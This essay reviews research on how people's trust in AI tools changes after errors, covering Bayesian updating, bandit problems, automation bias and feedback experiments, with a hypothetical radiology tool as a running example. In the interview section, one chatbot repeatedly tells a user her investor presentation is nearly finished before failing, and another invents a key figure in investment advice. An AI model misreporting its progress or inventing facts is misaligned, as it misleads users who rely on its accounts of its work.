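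*When algorithms err* reports two experiments that seem to show the opposite. A substantial error reduced reliance on a predictive algorithm more, and for longer, if it came when people had just started using the algorithm. A late error had a smaller, temporary effect. These results are compatible with those of Freel and colleagues if trust falls sharply just after a late error, which is when Freel and colleagues measured it, and then recovers with further use.

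Bayes' rule also predicts that early errors will lower an overseer's estimate more than later ones. In the five-use example, an error on the first use lowers the estimate by 13 points. If the overseer has already seen 40 right and 10 wrong answers, one more error lowers it by 1.4 points.

Confidently stated errors deserve extra weight if the system claims to be more certain than it should. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI system's answers to 50 visual puzzles, along with its stated confidence. Participants guessed whether each answer was right and then found out. Li and Steyvers modeled how each result changed a participant's baseline trust, meaning trust apart from the confidence stated for a particular answer:

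new baseline trust = old baseline trust + learning rate × (result − expected chance of being right)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an overconfident system, the learning rate was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. With an underconfident system, the pattern reversed, to 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. If people always gave a machine's failures more weight, the second pattern should not have appeared. Participants seem to have learned most from the results that best showed how the system's confidence was misleading. However, they had immediate feedback on every answer, and their task did not involve lung scans.

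The evidence on easy tasks is mixed. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids depended on how many failures people had seen, but not significantly on whether the failed diagrams were easy or hard. An unplanned follow-up analysis found a possible difference between easy and hard failures among people who rarely or never follow news and other content about AI, which later work would need to test.

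Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures as long as they can see the pattern. In their study, failures on easy and hard tasks were about equally noticeable, because anyone could compare the finished diagram with the sketch. Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how easily people could recognize a mistake and found an effect. How obvious a mistake is may therefore matter more than how easy the task was, though some failures, like the missed collapsed lung, are obvious mistakes on easy tasks.

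### Counting each failure twice

Harsh judgment and missing feedback can be combined in the five-use example. The tool is still right 80% of the time and overseers still leave if their estimate falls below 70%, but each wrong answer now counts as two:

expected accuracy = (4 + right answers) / (5 + right answers + 2 × wrong answers)

Models of trust in machines often allow for this asymmetry. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) gives successes and failures separate weights, and in one illustration a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also uses separate weights and sorts people into three types by how their trust changes, so no single ratio will fit everyone. The double weight given to failures here is assumed and was not estimated from the experiments.

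A wrong first answer now lowers the estimate to 4/7, or 57.1%, and the overseer leaves, as she did before. An error after one right answer lowers it to 5/8, and an error after two lowers it to 6/9. Both are below 70%, so these overseers leave too, although they would have stayed had they counted the error once. An error after three right answers lowers the estimate to exactly 70%. The overseer stays, but she leaves if the fifth answer is also wrong.

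The chances of leaving after the first, second, third and fifth uses are 20%, 16%, 12.8% and 2%. These add up to 51%, up from 28% when each error counted once. The next table compares these shares with what would happen if everyone saw all five answers.

| How overseers count errors | Share who leave the better tool within five uses, seeing nothing afterwards | Share with an estimate below 70% if everyone sees all five answers |
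|---|---|---|
| Once | 28% | 6% |
| Twice | 51% | 26% |

Harsh judgment and missing feedback do about equal damage here. With both, half of the overseers give up a tool that is better than what they return to. Harsh judgment helps when the tool is bad. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, 82% of overseers who count each error twice leave within five uses, compared with 61% of those who count each error once.

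Suppose an overseer stops using the tool after a wrong first answer but can still see its results. If she counts each error once, a single right answer brings her estimate back above 70%. If she counts each error twice, she needs to see three right answers in a row for her estimate to reach 70%. If the hospital has cancelled the contract, she sees no more answers, so her estimate doesn't change, whether she counts errors once or twice.

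Harsh judgment can also make distrust last even when people keep seeing a tool's results. If an overseer always counts errors twice, her estimate of the accuracy of a tool that is right 80% of the time will settle at 80/120, or 66.7%, however many results she sees. In the long run, she will accept a tool only if it is right more than about 82% of the time, even though the old method is right only 70% of the time. If an update raises the tool's accuracy to 95%, her estimate will climb toward 90%, but only if she can see the new results.

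## The case that giving up after a failure is reasonable

In the five-use example, every overseer who stopped using the tool that was right 80% of the time was mistaken, but only because all of them had a good tool. An overseer who has just bought a tool doesn't know whether it is good. She can follow the best policy available to her and still permanently give up a good one.

### Beliefs that are right on average

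Suppose half of all AI tools save a hospital 10 minutes a day and the other half waste 10 minutes. A hundred overseers each try a different tool, and the first day's results correctly indicate whether a tool saves or wastes time 60% of the time. Fifty overseers get a bad first impression. By Bayes' rule, each of their tools has a 40% chance of being good, so they stop because they expect to lose 2 minutes a day by continuing. The other 50 keep using their tools until they know whether they save time. Thirty of them find that their tool saves 10 minutes a day, and 20 find that it wastes 10.

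Seventy of the 100 people now think their tool wastes time, although only 50 of the tools do. The average belief is still zero, which is also the true average, because the 30 confident optimists balance the 20 confident pessimists and 50 mild ones. Of the 50 people who stopped early, 20 had a good tool, but they could not have known that from what they had seen.

Denrell proves that both results hold more generally. If learners follow Bayes' rule and their options really vary as they assume, their average belief stays equal to the average they started with, however they decide how much more to sample. A rational learner cannot expect new evidence to raise her estimate on balance, because if she did, she should have raised it already. But when payoffs and starting beliefs are normally distributed and a better first impression leads to a larger sample, most learners finish below that average.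 (Learners who take simple averages, by contrast, end up too low even on average.)

In Denrell's simulations, the options' true means averaged zero, and learners followed the same sampling rule as in his two-period example. The share of learners who ended with a negative belief was 53.4% when the payoffs had a variance of 1 and 57.7% when the variance was 5, even though all the learners knew that only half of the options had a negative mean. Learners with negative beliefs had seen fewer payoffs, so their beliefs were less extreme than those of learners with positive beliefs.

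*Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that systematic errors can arise even among people who know how their sample came about and process it perfectly. A pattern of underestimates is therefore not enough to show that people reasoned badly or failed to notice how lopsided their experience was.

Leaving also looks more reasonable in the five-use example if tools really vary in accuracy as the overseers believed at the start. In that case, 29% of overseers would leave within five uses, and the tools they left would be right 66% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the old method.

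### Why the best policy can end with the worse option

Economists and statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. The player may have to accept a lower payoff to learn more about the options.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how many customers will pay a high price. He showed that even a seller who experiments optimally can settle permanently on the worse price. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the opportunity cost of experimenting and recast his problem with only two customers.

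In a numerical version of the model, every customer will pay 60 cents, and an unknown share will pay a dollar. The seller thinks every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If she asks the first customer for a dollar, she expects to earn 50 cents instead of a certain 60, so the test costs her 10 cents. If the customer accepts, she will expect 67 cents from asking the second customer for a dollar, about 7 cents more than the safe price. The chance of acceptance is one half, so the test gains her only 3.3 cents on average, less than it costs. She should therefore charge both customers 60 cents. Because everyone accepts that price, she will never find out if 90% of her customers would have paid a dollar.

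The same test would be worth running if there were more customers to come. The number of future uses matters just as much for an AI tool. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad. A good tool is right two times in three, a bad one is right one time in three, and the old method is right half the time. After each task, there is a fixed chance that the overseer will have no more tasks of this kind.

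*On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) describes the best policy for problems like this, which is to use the uncertain option as long as the probability that it is good stays above a cut-off, then switch permanently to the safe one. The overseer doesn't go back because she learns nothing about the tool while using the old method. Her belief about the tool therefore doesn't change, so if leaving was right, staying away is still right. In this example, she reaches the cut-off when wrong answers outnumber right ones by a certain margin.

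| Number of tasks the overseer expects | Margin of wrong over right answers at which she should leave | Chance that she abandons a good tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 15% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.4% |

Even the overseer with a 15% chance of abandoning a good tool is doing as well as anyone could with so few tasks left. But the table gives little support for leaving after one ordinary error when years of work remain. The overseers in the five-use example were too hasty by this standard because they considered only the next task. After a wrong first answer, they expected the tool to be right 66.7% of the time, so using it once more would have lowered their expected accuracy on that task by 3.3 points. For anyone with at least four tasks left, the chance of discovering a good tool outweighs that loss.

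Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that under fairly broad assumptions about starting beliefs, the average loss from choosing worse options shrinks toward zero as learners become more patient. Impatient learners, however, can keep choosing a worse option. In one example, commuters choose between a road with a known delay and another that they think is probably slower. If each trip matters less than a third as much to them as the one before, nobody ever tries the second road, even though it would have no delay because nobody is on it.

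However, even a patient learner can still miss the better option. Fudenberg and He describe a learner who starts out 90% sure of one exact theory, in which the familiar option always yields a half and the other yields nothing. The other option in fact yields 1. She would try it if the familiar option ever yielded something other than a half, because that would refute her theory, but it never does. No matter how patient she is, her best policy is to wait for such a surprise, so she never tries the other option.

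Learners who choose how much of something to do, rather than whether to do it, can also stay wrong. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) consider decisions such as setting a price or an advertising budget. As a seller grows confident about the best price, she strays from it less and less, and without varied prices she cannot find out how demand responds to price. They find that the best strategy generally fails to reveal the truth to anyone who values the future even slightly less than the present, and a rational seller may know this when she chooses that strategy. Similarly, a hospital that settles on sending a tenth of its films to an AI tool could remain wrong about what would happen if it sent half. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data or compulsory experiments could change their conclusion, and many overseers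 could get one or the other.

### Severe errors and shared defects

The calculations so far treat all wrong answers as equally harmful. Suppose an X-ray tool saves five minutes per film, but a missed collapsed lung does as much harm as losing 500 hours of work. One such miss cancels the time saved on 6,000 films. An overseer could therefore accept that a tool makes fewer errors than her doctors and still be right to switch it off if its errors are more dangerous.

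Risk aversion strengthens the case for giving up the system. *Experimentation under Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Risk* (Miao and Wang, 2007) models an entrepreneur who learns over time how good her business is but cannot fully insure herself against its failure. If she is risk-averse enough, she may close it even though its expected value is positive. The head of radiology may be in a similar position if a second miss on a lung scan would end her career. Giving up the system could then be reasonable for her without being best for the hospital or its patients, who would lose the benefit of any correct readings it would have made.

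An AI failure can also reveal a wider problem than a human error usually does. A doctor who misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray may have been tired, and a colleague might well have caught it. If an AI tool misses one, the cause may be a defect that affects every similar X-ray at every hospital running the same version, and checking the result with a second copy of the tool would not help.

Suppose the head of radiology thinks there is a 10% chance that her tool has a defect that makes it miss half of all collapsed lungs. Without the defect, it would miss one in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, a single miss raises the probability of the defect from 10% to 85%, but an ordinary error late in a long run of answers barely changes an overseer's estimate. If she reacts far more strongly to the missed collapsed lung than to an ordinary mistake, she may be reasoning soundly. Observers could easily mistake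 her reaction for algorithm aversion, especially if they recorded only how far her trust fell.

### When a retrial pays

An overseer who was right to leave still has to decide whether to come back. A retrial, meaning using or testing a system again after having stopped using it, is worth its cost if:

chance that the system is now better × gain per use × number of future uses > cost of the test

Suppose an office worker thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI tool she abandoned would now save her 5 minutes per task. She has 400 such tasks ahead of her, and testing the tool would take 30 minutes. The expected saving is 0.10 × 5 × 400, or 200 minutes, so she should run the test. Even with a 2% chance, the expected saving would be 40 minutes, and the test would still be worth running. When a test is short and the task is frequent, never trying the tool again is hard to defend.

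A rare but serious error can reverse the answer. Suppose that even the improved tool makes one serious error in every 200 tasks, and that each takes 20 hours to put right. That averages 6 minutes per task, which turns the saving of 5 minutes into a loss of 1. Testing the tool would then waste half an hour, and such a short test would rarely reveal so infrequent an error. If the worker saw none and adopted the tool for all 400 tasks, she would lose another 400 minutes on average. With these numbers, the retrial is worthwhile only if a serious error takes less than 850 minutes, or about 14 hours, to put right.

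The rule also depends on an unimproved tool failing the test. Suppose instead that an unimproved tool has a 30% chance of passing and, if it passes, causes one 20-hour error before the worker gives it up, while an improved tool makes no serious errors. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1,200, or 324 minutes, more than the 200 minutes she hoped to gain.

### If the system changes while nobody is using it

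The argument for never returning to a tool assumes that the tool stays the same. An overseer who allows that it may have changed cannot rely on her old estimate of it indefinitely.

Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance each month that an update fixes the tool. The chance that it has been fixed is then 14% after three months and 46% after a year. If she was 85% sure after the missed lung that the tool had a serious defect, she should be only about 46% sure a year later that it still has one, because the failure is now weaker evidence about the current version.

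A retrial becomes more valuable as the chance that the tool has been fixed grows. Suppose a careful test takes 10 hours instead of 30 minutes, and a fixed tool would still save 5 minutes on each of 400 tasks. The test is worth the time only if the chance of improvement is at least 30%. With a 5% chance of a fix each month, the cumulative chance reaches 30% in the seventh month. An overseer who was right not to retest after one month would then be wrong to rule out a retest, even if she had heard nothing about the tool in between.

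Leaving an option for good can still be the best policy in a changing world if the option gets worse when neglected. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) analyzes an uncertain option that, as a skill might, improves while a person uses it and deteriorates while she uses the safe one. AI systems are usually different because their developers keep working on them after a particular customer leaves. An economist who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after one got a proof wrong would have had good grounds at the time, but three years later GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 generated the proofs in Fudenberg and He's paper.

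When a tool changes rapidly, its past successes also become weaker evidence of how well it works now. An update can introduce a defect as well as remove one, so even an overseer who has never stopped using the tool may have reason to test it again.

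## The case that people rely on AI too much even after errors

Some researchers think that most people keep using AI after it makes a mistake, and that accepting its wrong answers is a greater danger than abandoning it. This tendency to accept wrong answers is usually called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The same report cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

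Evidence that people keep using an AI system after it makes errors doesn't show that they rely on it too much, unless they also accept its wrong answers. The head of radiology, for example, could have kept her tool without accepting its mistakes by asking a doctor to check every film it cleared.

### How far reliance falls after errors

The experiments by Jones and colleagues directly measure how often people accept wrong answers. Each participant had five conversations with an AI assistant. In the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's initial answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched. In two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In a third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the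 assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Participants given feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Assistant's earlier answers | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | All right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | All right | 67% | 38% |
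| Sure, and correct | All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. An assistant that had been wrong all four times still talked people out of a correct answer 48% of the time, although they had been about 95% sure of these answers on average.

With feedback, that figure fell to 21%, which was not significantly above chance. Seeing errors therefore reduced people's reliance, which counts against the idea that people ignore a machine's mistakes. But when participants were unsure, 61% still sided with an assistant they had just seen fail four times, compared with about 40% expected from guessing. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many of them relied on an assistant they did not trust. This result may be closer to everyday use than the one for confident participants, because people mostly ask AI about things they don't already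 know.

Participants without feedback resisted some of the assistant's errors. In the third experiment's first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet people who rejected many of its wrong answers relied on it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Similarly, a doctor who overrules an X-ray tool may not lower her opinion of it until a later scan confirms her judgment.

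A fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared AI advisors with human ones. The first time an advisor disagreed with them, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50%. In the last conversation, they followed an AI 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been wrong half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%.

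A poor record therefore made a difference of 35 points for the AI and only 6 for the human, which resembles what the harsh-judgment account predicts. Even so, people followed an AI that had been wrong half the time about as often as a human who had never been wrong, because reliance on the AI started so much higher. However, the human advisors often knew little about the questions and may have explained even correct answers badly, so this is not a clean comparison of how people judge humans and machines.

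In all four experiments, the researchers told the advisors to be persuasive, and participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. Participants also had to complete all five conversations, so nobody could stop using an assistant that kept failing. The results show how much people rely on advice they are given, but not whether they would have chosen to use the assistant again.

### Why people keep a tool that has failed them

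Outside the laboratory, people can stop using an AI system that fails them, but some keep using it even after serious failures. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews in their homes and offices. One business owner, called Rhonda in the study, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had done far more for her overall, including helping her leave a religious cult.

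Beacock and colleagues conclude that when people weigh errors against a feeling that AI makes them more capable, the feeling often matters more to them. If they are right, an overseer could lower her estimate of a tool's accuracy after a failure and still keep the tool, because accuracy was never her main reason for using it.

Other people in the study expected errors from the start. A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and found out only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. A failure lowers trust less when expectations were low. Under Bayes' rule, if someone's estimate of a system's accuracy carries the weight of ten past cases, one error lowers that estimate by 8.6 points if it started at 95%, but by only 4.5 points if it started at 50%.

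Some users blamed themselves for failures, which left them no reason to think less of the tool. One woman kept getting stuck revising work emails over and over with ChatGPT, then berated herself for wasting time.

These interviews explain why people keep using a chatbot after it makes errors, but they don't establish that doing so was a mistake. Rhonda may have been right that the chatbot was worth keeping, and the medical student's distrust may keep him from relying on the next figure it invents. Google funded the research, makes one of the chatbots in the study, and employs several of the researchers.

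People may also keep using a tool because they feel they have little choice. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used chatbots. It describes a cycle in which a failure alerts a student to a risk, the student adopts a safeguard such as checking the output, and the student then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk. One reason is that students who refuse to use AI may fall behind those who do. The next failure starts the cycle again.

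Continued use under this kind of pressure is weak evidence of how much people trust a system. But these students, like the nurse whose ward requires her to use an AI system, will still see whether the chatbot gets better.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analyzed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates, from December 2022 to January 2024. Students tended to send fewer messages after weeks with more wrong or inconsistent answers, but those who had received more such answers tended to use ChatGPT over a longer period. Both findings could be true if bad answers discourage students for a week but not permanently.

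The finding about longer use is the weaker of the two. The statistical model had 23 predictors for only 36 students, and people who use a chatbot for longer have more time to run into bad answers. The researchers also had to treat each student's last donated message as the end of use, although the student may have kept using ChatGPT afterwards.

The strongest predictor of heavier use the following week was the number of times ChatGPT had apologized for a mistake. Ammari and colleagues think students valued it when ChatGPT acknowledged the problem and fixed it. An apology without a fix appealed to them less. In one 91-turn conversation, ChatGPT apologized in 15 turns without ever producing working code, and the student gave up on it.

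Usage records can also hide that people have stopped using a system for harder tasks. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects people's conversations with language models and their accounts of how they went, quotes a user who got frustrated and went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. Another stopped because troubleshooting had become too much work. A conversation could look productive and get a positive rating, and only the user's note about the outcome showed that it had failed. Someone who now gives ChatGPT only easy tasks still counts as a regular user, but she won't notice if it gets better at hard ones.

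### What people do after an apparent mistake

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, looked for a reaction to errors in a much larger set of decisions. In each of 160 rounds, 377 people saw a photograph of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then told them whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. They never learned the person's true age.

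Participants got no feedback, so they could only suspect that the AI had made a mistake. Kovach and colleagues therefore looked for rounds in which a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant moved their answer by no more than five points. They counted only participants who had already changed an answer at least once. In the round after such an apparent mistake, participants revised their answers 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other rounds.

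Most of this gap may come from differences between participants rather than a loss of trust. Suppose half of the participants revise 5% of their answers and the other half revise 35%, whatever the AI has just done. People who rarely revise will produce more of these apparent mistakes, because an apparent mistake is counted only when the person ignored the AI. If they account for four in five of them, the revision rate in the next round will be 11%, against about 20% otherwise, even though nobody has changed their behavior.

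When Kovach and colleagues compared each participant with their own usual behavior and controlled for the round, the AI's recommendation and the person's initial belief, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People still moved slightly less toward the AI's recommendation, a statistically significant drop.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that an apparent mistake has little immediate effect, but it does not show over-reliance. The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its recommendation and only 66% afterwards, because they left their answers unchanged in 79% of rounds. They would have done better by copying the AI every time. Kovach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Agarwal and others in which radiologists also gave too little weight to an AI's predictions.

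Other research also finds that people often reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. Under-reliance can therefore be high even among people who have not stopped using a system.

People react more strongly to an AI's errors when they find out that following it made their answers less accurate. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first guess, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their guess. Seeing the true outcomes made them rely on the AI more overall. But they relied on it significantly less in later rounds if they had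 followed its advice and it turned out to be worse than their first guess.

Some then moved away from the AI's prediction. For instance, a person who first guesses 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 35% has a weight of advice of −0.25. Because the AI was better at the task than people were, going against it tended to make their predictions worse. The head of radiology's experience was more like this than like an unconfirmed disagreement about someone's age, since she had relied on the tool to clear the film and knew that it had been wrong.

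### Failures that people have not met yet

People can also rely too much on a system because they haven't seen it fail. In choice experiments without AI, people who learn about their options from experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) credits this finding, known as the underweighting of rare events, to Barron and Erev (2003) and to Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004). When people instead read a description of the odds, the standard theory predicts that they will give rare events too much weight. An overseer who reads that a tool makes one serious error in 200 tasks may therefore worry more about such errors than one who has used the tool for months.

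The simplest reason is that a short run of experience often includes no rare events. If each task has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious error, about 61% of users will see none in their first 100 tasks (0.995^100), 30% will see one, and 9% will see more than one.

If users judge the tool only by what they have seen, 61% will think it never makes serious errors, and the rest will think it makes them at least twice as often as it does. The average estimate is exactly right, but most users expect too few errors.

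This matters a good deal if the rare errors are serious, like the 20-hour errors that turned the office worker's saving of 5 minutes per task into a loss. After 100 tasks, 61% of workers with such a tool would have met no such error, saved 500 minutes each, and seen no reason to stop using it.

More experience helps only if people remember it. Someone who has used the tool 1,000 times but judges it by her last 20 tasks will find no serious errors among them 90% of the time. People also discover some errors late. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a participant thought a chatbot's recipe looked useful, but when they cooked it, they found that parts were confusing and that it made less food than expected. Until users discover such an error, they will remember the answer as good.

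Even when people see a rare event, it may not affect their choices immediately. In choice experiments, people's sensitivity to a rare event tends to fall for about three trials afterward, then rise to a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event before fading again. If overseers react the same way, a study that measures only their next decision could miss most of a failure's effect. Kovach and colleagues measured only the next round, although the "mistakes" they studied were disagreements and not especially rare.

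The underweighting of rare events is compatible with the hot stove effect because it applies to people who have not yet experienced a rare failure, while the hot stove effect applies to people who stop using the system after one.

### The people who left

Studies of current users can't show how many people stay after a failure, because they leave out everyone who quit. Suppose 1,000 people each do 100 tasks with a tool that makes a serious error in one task out of 200, on average. About 394 of them will meet at least one serious error. If half of those people quit, 197 remain, along with the 606 who have seen no serious error. A researcher who interviews these 803 current users will find that everyone among them who met a serious error kept using the tool.

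She would find the same thing even if nine in ten people had quit. Her interviews might explain well why some people stay, as those by Beacock and colleagues do, but she could not conclude from them that staying is typical.

When people quit after a serious error, the share of current users who have experienced one falls. If nobody quits, that share will be 39%. It drops to 25% if half of those who experience one quit, and to 6% if nine in ten do. A researcher who knew how often the tool failed could use this share to estimate how many people had left, provided that users noticed and remembered the errors.

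Beacock and colleagues recruited their main participants because they used a chatbot every day. This suited a study of long-term use, but it excluded anyone who had stopped using chatbots. Viana and colleagues interviewed only one person who did not use chatbots. They also report that some students lost trust in AI and stopped using it for certain purposes, which a count of current users would not show.

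It also matters whether people leave one system or stop using AI altogether. One salesman in the study by Beacock and colleagues switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a task, and DeepSeek solved it immediately. He still used AI daily, but if he had stopped giving ChatGPT such tasks, he would not have found out when it became able to do them. A hospital that replaced one X-ray tool with another would likewise still be using AI but would not find out if the old tool improved.

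Experiments that assign people to a system also miss those who would quit, because participants can't stop using it. When Dietvorst and colleagues gave people a choice, many of those who had seen the model make errors chose not to rely on it. People who still see a system's answers may therefore rely on it heavily while those who have stopped using it continue to distrust it. To measure both, researchers would have to recruit people before they first use a system and keep in touch with those who stop.

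## Does missing feedback make distrust last?

In the bean game, players judged good beans as accurately as bad ones when they could also see the effects of beans they had refused. If the sampling account is right, this full feedback should also restore trust in a good AI tool. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with strangers, bags of colored balls and simulated AI systems, and the results are mixed.

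### Strangers in a trust game

The clearest support comes from a study of trust between people. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) suggested that people underrate strangers, as players underrated good beans, because they never find out that a stranger they distrusted would have been honest.

They tested this with an economic game. According to Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap*, each of 120 participants had €7.50 and could keep it or give it to a stranger. If they gave it away, it became €30, and the stranger either returned half or kept everything. Participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and made the choice for each one. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe three versions of the feedback in *Trust as a personal resource*. Some participants never learned what any stranger did, some learned it only for the strangers they had trusted, and some learned it for all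 56.

Participants expected 52% of the strangers to return half the money, but 80% did. Handing over €7.50 would bring back €7.80 on average at the expected rate, which is hardly worth the risk, but it brings back €12 at the actual rate. Participants who got feedback on every stranger raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. The others did not notice that they had been too pessimistic. Participants underrated the strangers even when they were paid for accurate estimates, so carelessness does not explain the pessimism.

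Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that full feedback made the bias vanish. The effect appears somewhat smaller in Dean's figures, where full feedback closed about two-thirds of the gap and left an estimate of 71%, still 9 points too low.

People who saw results only for the strangers they trusted learned little, even though most of those results must have been good. They could still assume that the strangers they turned down were less honest. Suppose a participant trusts 28 of the 56 strangers and 22 of them return the money. She can still believe that only 52% of all the strangers are honest if she thinks that just 7 of the 28 she turned down would have returned it. That is easy to believe if she thinks she is good at reading faces, and she never sees what those 28 would have done, so she can't find out if she is wrong.

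People who use an AI tool selectively can make the same mistake. A doctor who accepts only the answers that look plausible to her, and finds that most are right, may conclude that she is good at spotting bad ones. If she never learns how many of the rejected answers were also right, she will underrate the tool even if she uses it every day.

Ordinary experience does not seem to correct this kind of pessimism. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report on 51 seminars in which senior managers of an international bank played a similar game. In every seminar, the managers underestimated by at least 15% how many people would prove trustworthy.

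The experiment shows that full feedback can correct participants' existing low opinion of people in general, but not that it would restore trust in a particular stranger who had just kept the €30. The second case is closer to that of an overseer whose tool has failed.

People also trust strangers more than their beliefs would justify, which gives them more feedback than they would otherwise get. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which participants put the chance of getting their money back at 45% and 59% on average. The same participants said they would want a 62% or 75% chance before taking an equivalent gamble. Only 30% expected good enough odds to justify handing over the money, but 64% handed it over in one study and 56% in the other.

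Dunning and colleagues think people hand over the money because refusing would insult the other person. An overseer probably feels no such obligation to an X-ray tool. If so, she will give a tool she distrusts fewer chances than an equally distrusted stranger, and her low opinion of the tool should last longer.

Fetchenhauer and colleagues also planned a follow-up in which people would play the game repeatedly. Their main prediction, given in Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, was that trust and trustworthiness would both decline steadily if players learned nothing about how their partners had behaved, and rise steadily if they did learn it. Even if the follow-up confirmed this hypothesis, we would learn little about AI from it, because people may become more trustworthy when they see that others trust them, but a doctor's trust does not make an X-ray tool more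 accurate.

### A false belief about two identical bags

Another way to test the sampling account is to give people a false belief and see whether it survives partial feedback. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) did this in *The road not taken*, again without AI, using two bags of colored balls. Both bags had the same mix, with three balls of one color for every ball of the other.

Participants first watched 16 draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other. If the common color was blue, they saw 9 blue and 3 yellow balls from the first bag, and 3 blue and 1 yellow from the second. The proportions are identical, but people tend to link the bag they see most often with the color they see most often. On average, participants came to think a blue ball was 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to come out of the first bag than the second.

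Vanlooy and colleagues then told them what each color was worth and let them make 84 draws of their own. Participants saw only the result from the bag they chose. In the first experiment, 300 people won either 10 points or nothing on each draw. In the second, 301 people began with £5 that they had supposedly earned, and lost either 10 points or nothing on each draw. In both experiments, the better result came up 75% of the time for about half the participants and 25% of the time for the rest.

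| What participants could win or lose | How often the better result came up | Believed difference between the bags before the 84 draws | Believed difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 10 points or nothing | 75% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Win 10 points or nothing | 25% | 13 points | 2 points |
| Lose 10 points or nothing | 75% | 9 points | 7 points |
| Lose 10 points or nothing | 25% | 14 points | 1 point |

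Of the four final differences, only the 7-point difference among people who seldom lost was statistically distinguishable from zero. Everyone had partial feedback, so partial feedback alone is not enough to make a false belief last.

Missing observations probably explain only part of the belief that did last. The people who held it still drew from the bag they thought was worse 40% of the time, or about 34 times on average. Some must have drawn from it much less often, but most had plenty of chances to find out that the bags were the same.

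Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people who are trying to avoid a loss credit their own choice when no loss occurs. Someone who draws from the "safe" bag and loses nothing thinks the bag protected her, although the other one would have been just as safe. Similarly, if three months pass without another missed collapsed lung, the head of radiology may credit her decision to switch off the tool. But perhaps no similar film came in, or one did and the tool would have caught it too.

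Vanlooy and colleagues based their design on an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2020), in which each draw either won or lost points. There, the false belief lasted among people who won 75% of the time and disappeared among those who won 25%. People who usually win have little reason to try the other bag, while people who usually lose keep switching and discover that the bags are alike. By the same logic, distrust of an AI tool should last longest where people are doing well without it. A hospital whose doctors sort 95 of every 100 films correctly has less reason to try the tool again than one that can't keep up with its films.

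The evidence that losses preserve false beliefs better than gains is weaker than it looks in the table. Among people who usually got the better result, the final belief was 7 points with losses and 4 points with gains. Individual answers varied so much that a gap this small could easily be due to chance. Vanlooy and colleagues also ran the two experiments separately and advise caution in comparing them.

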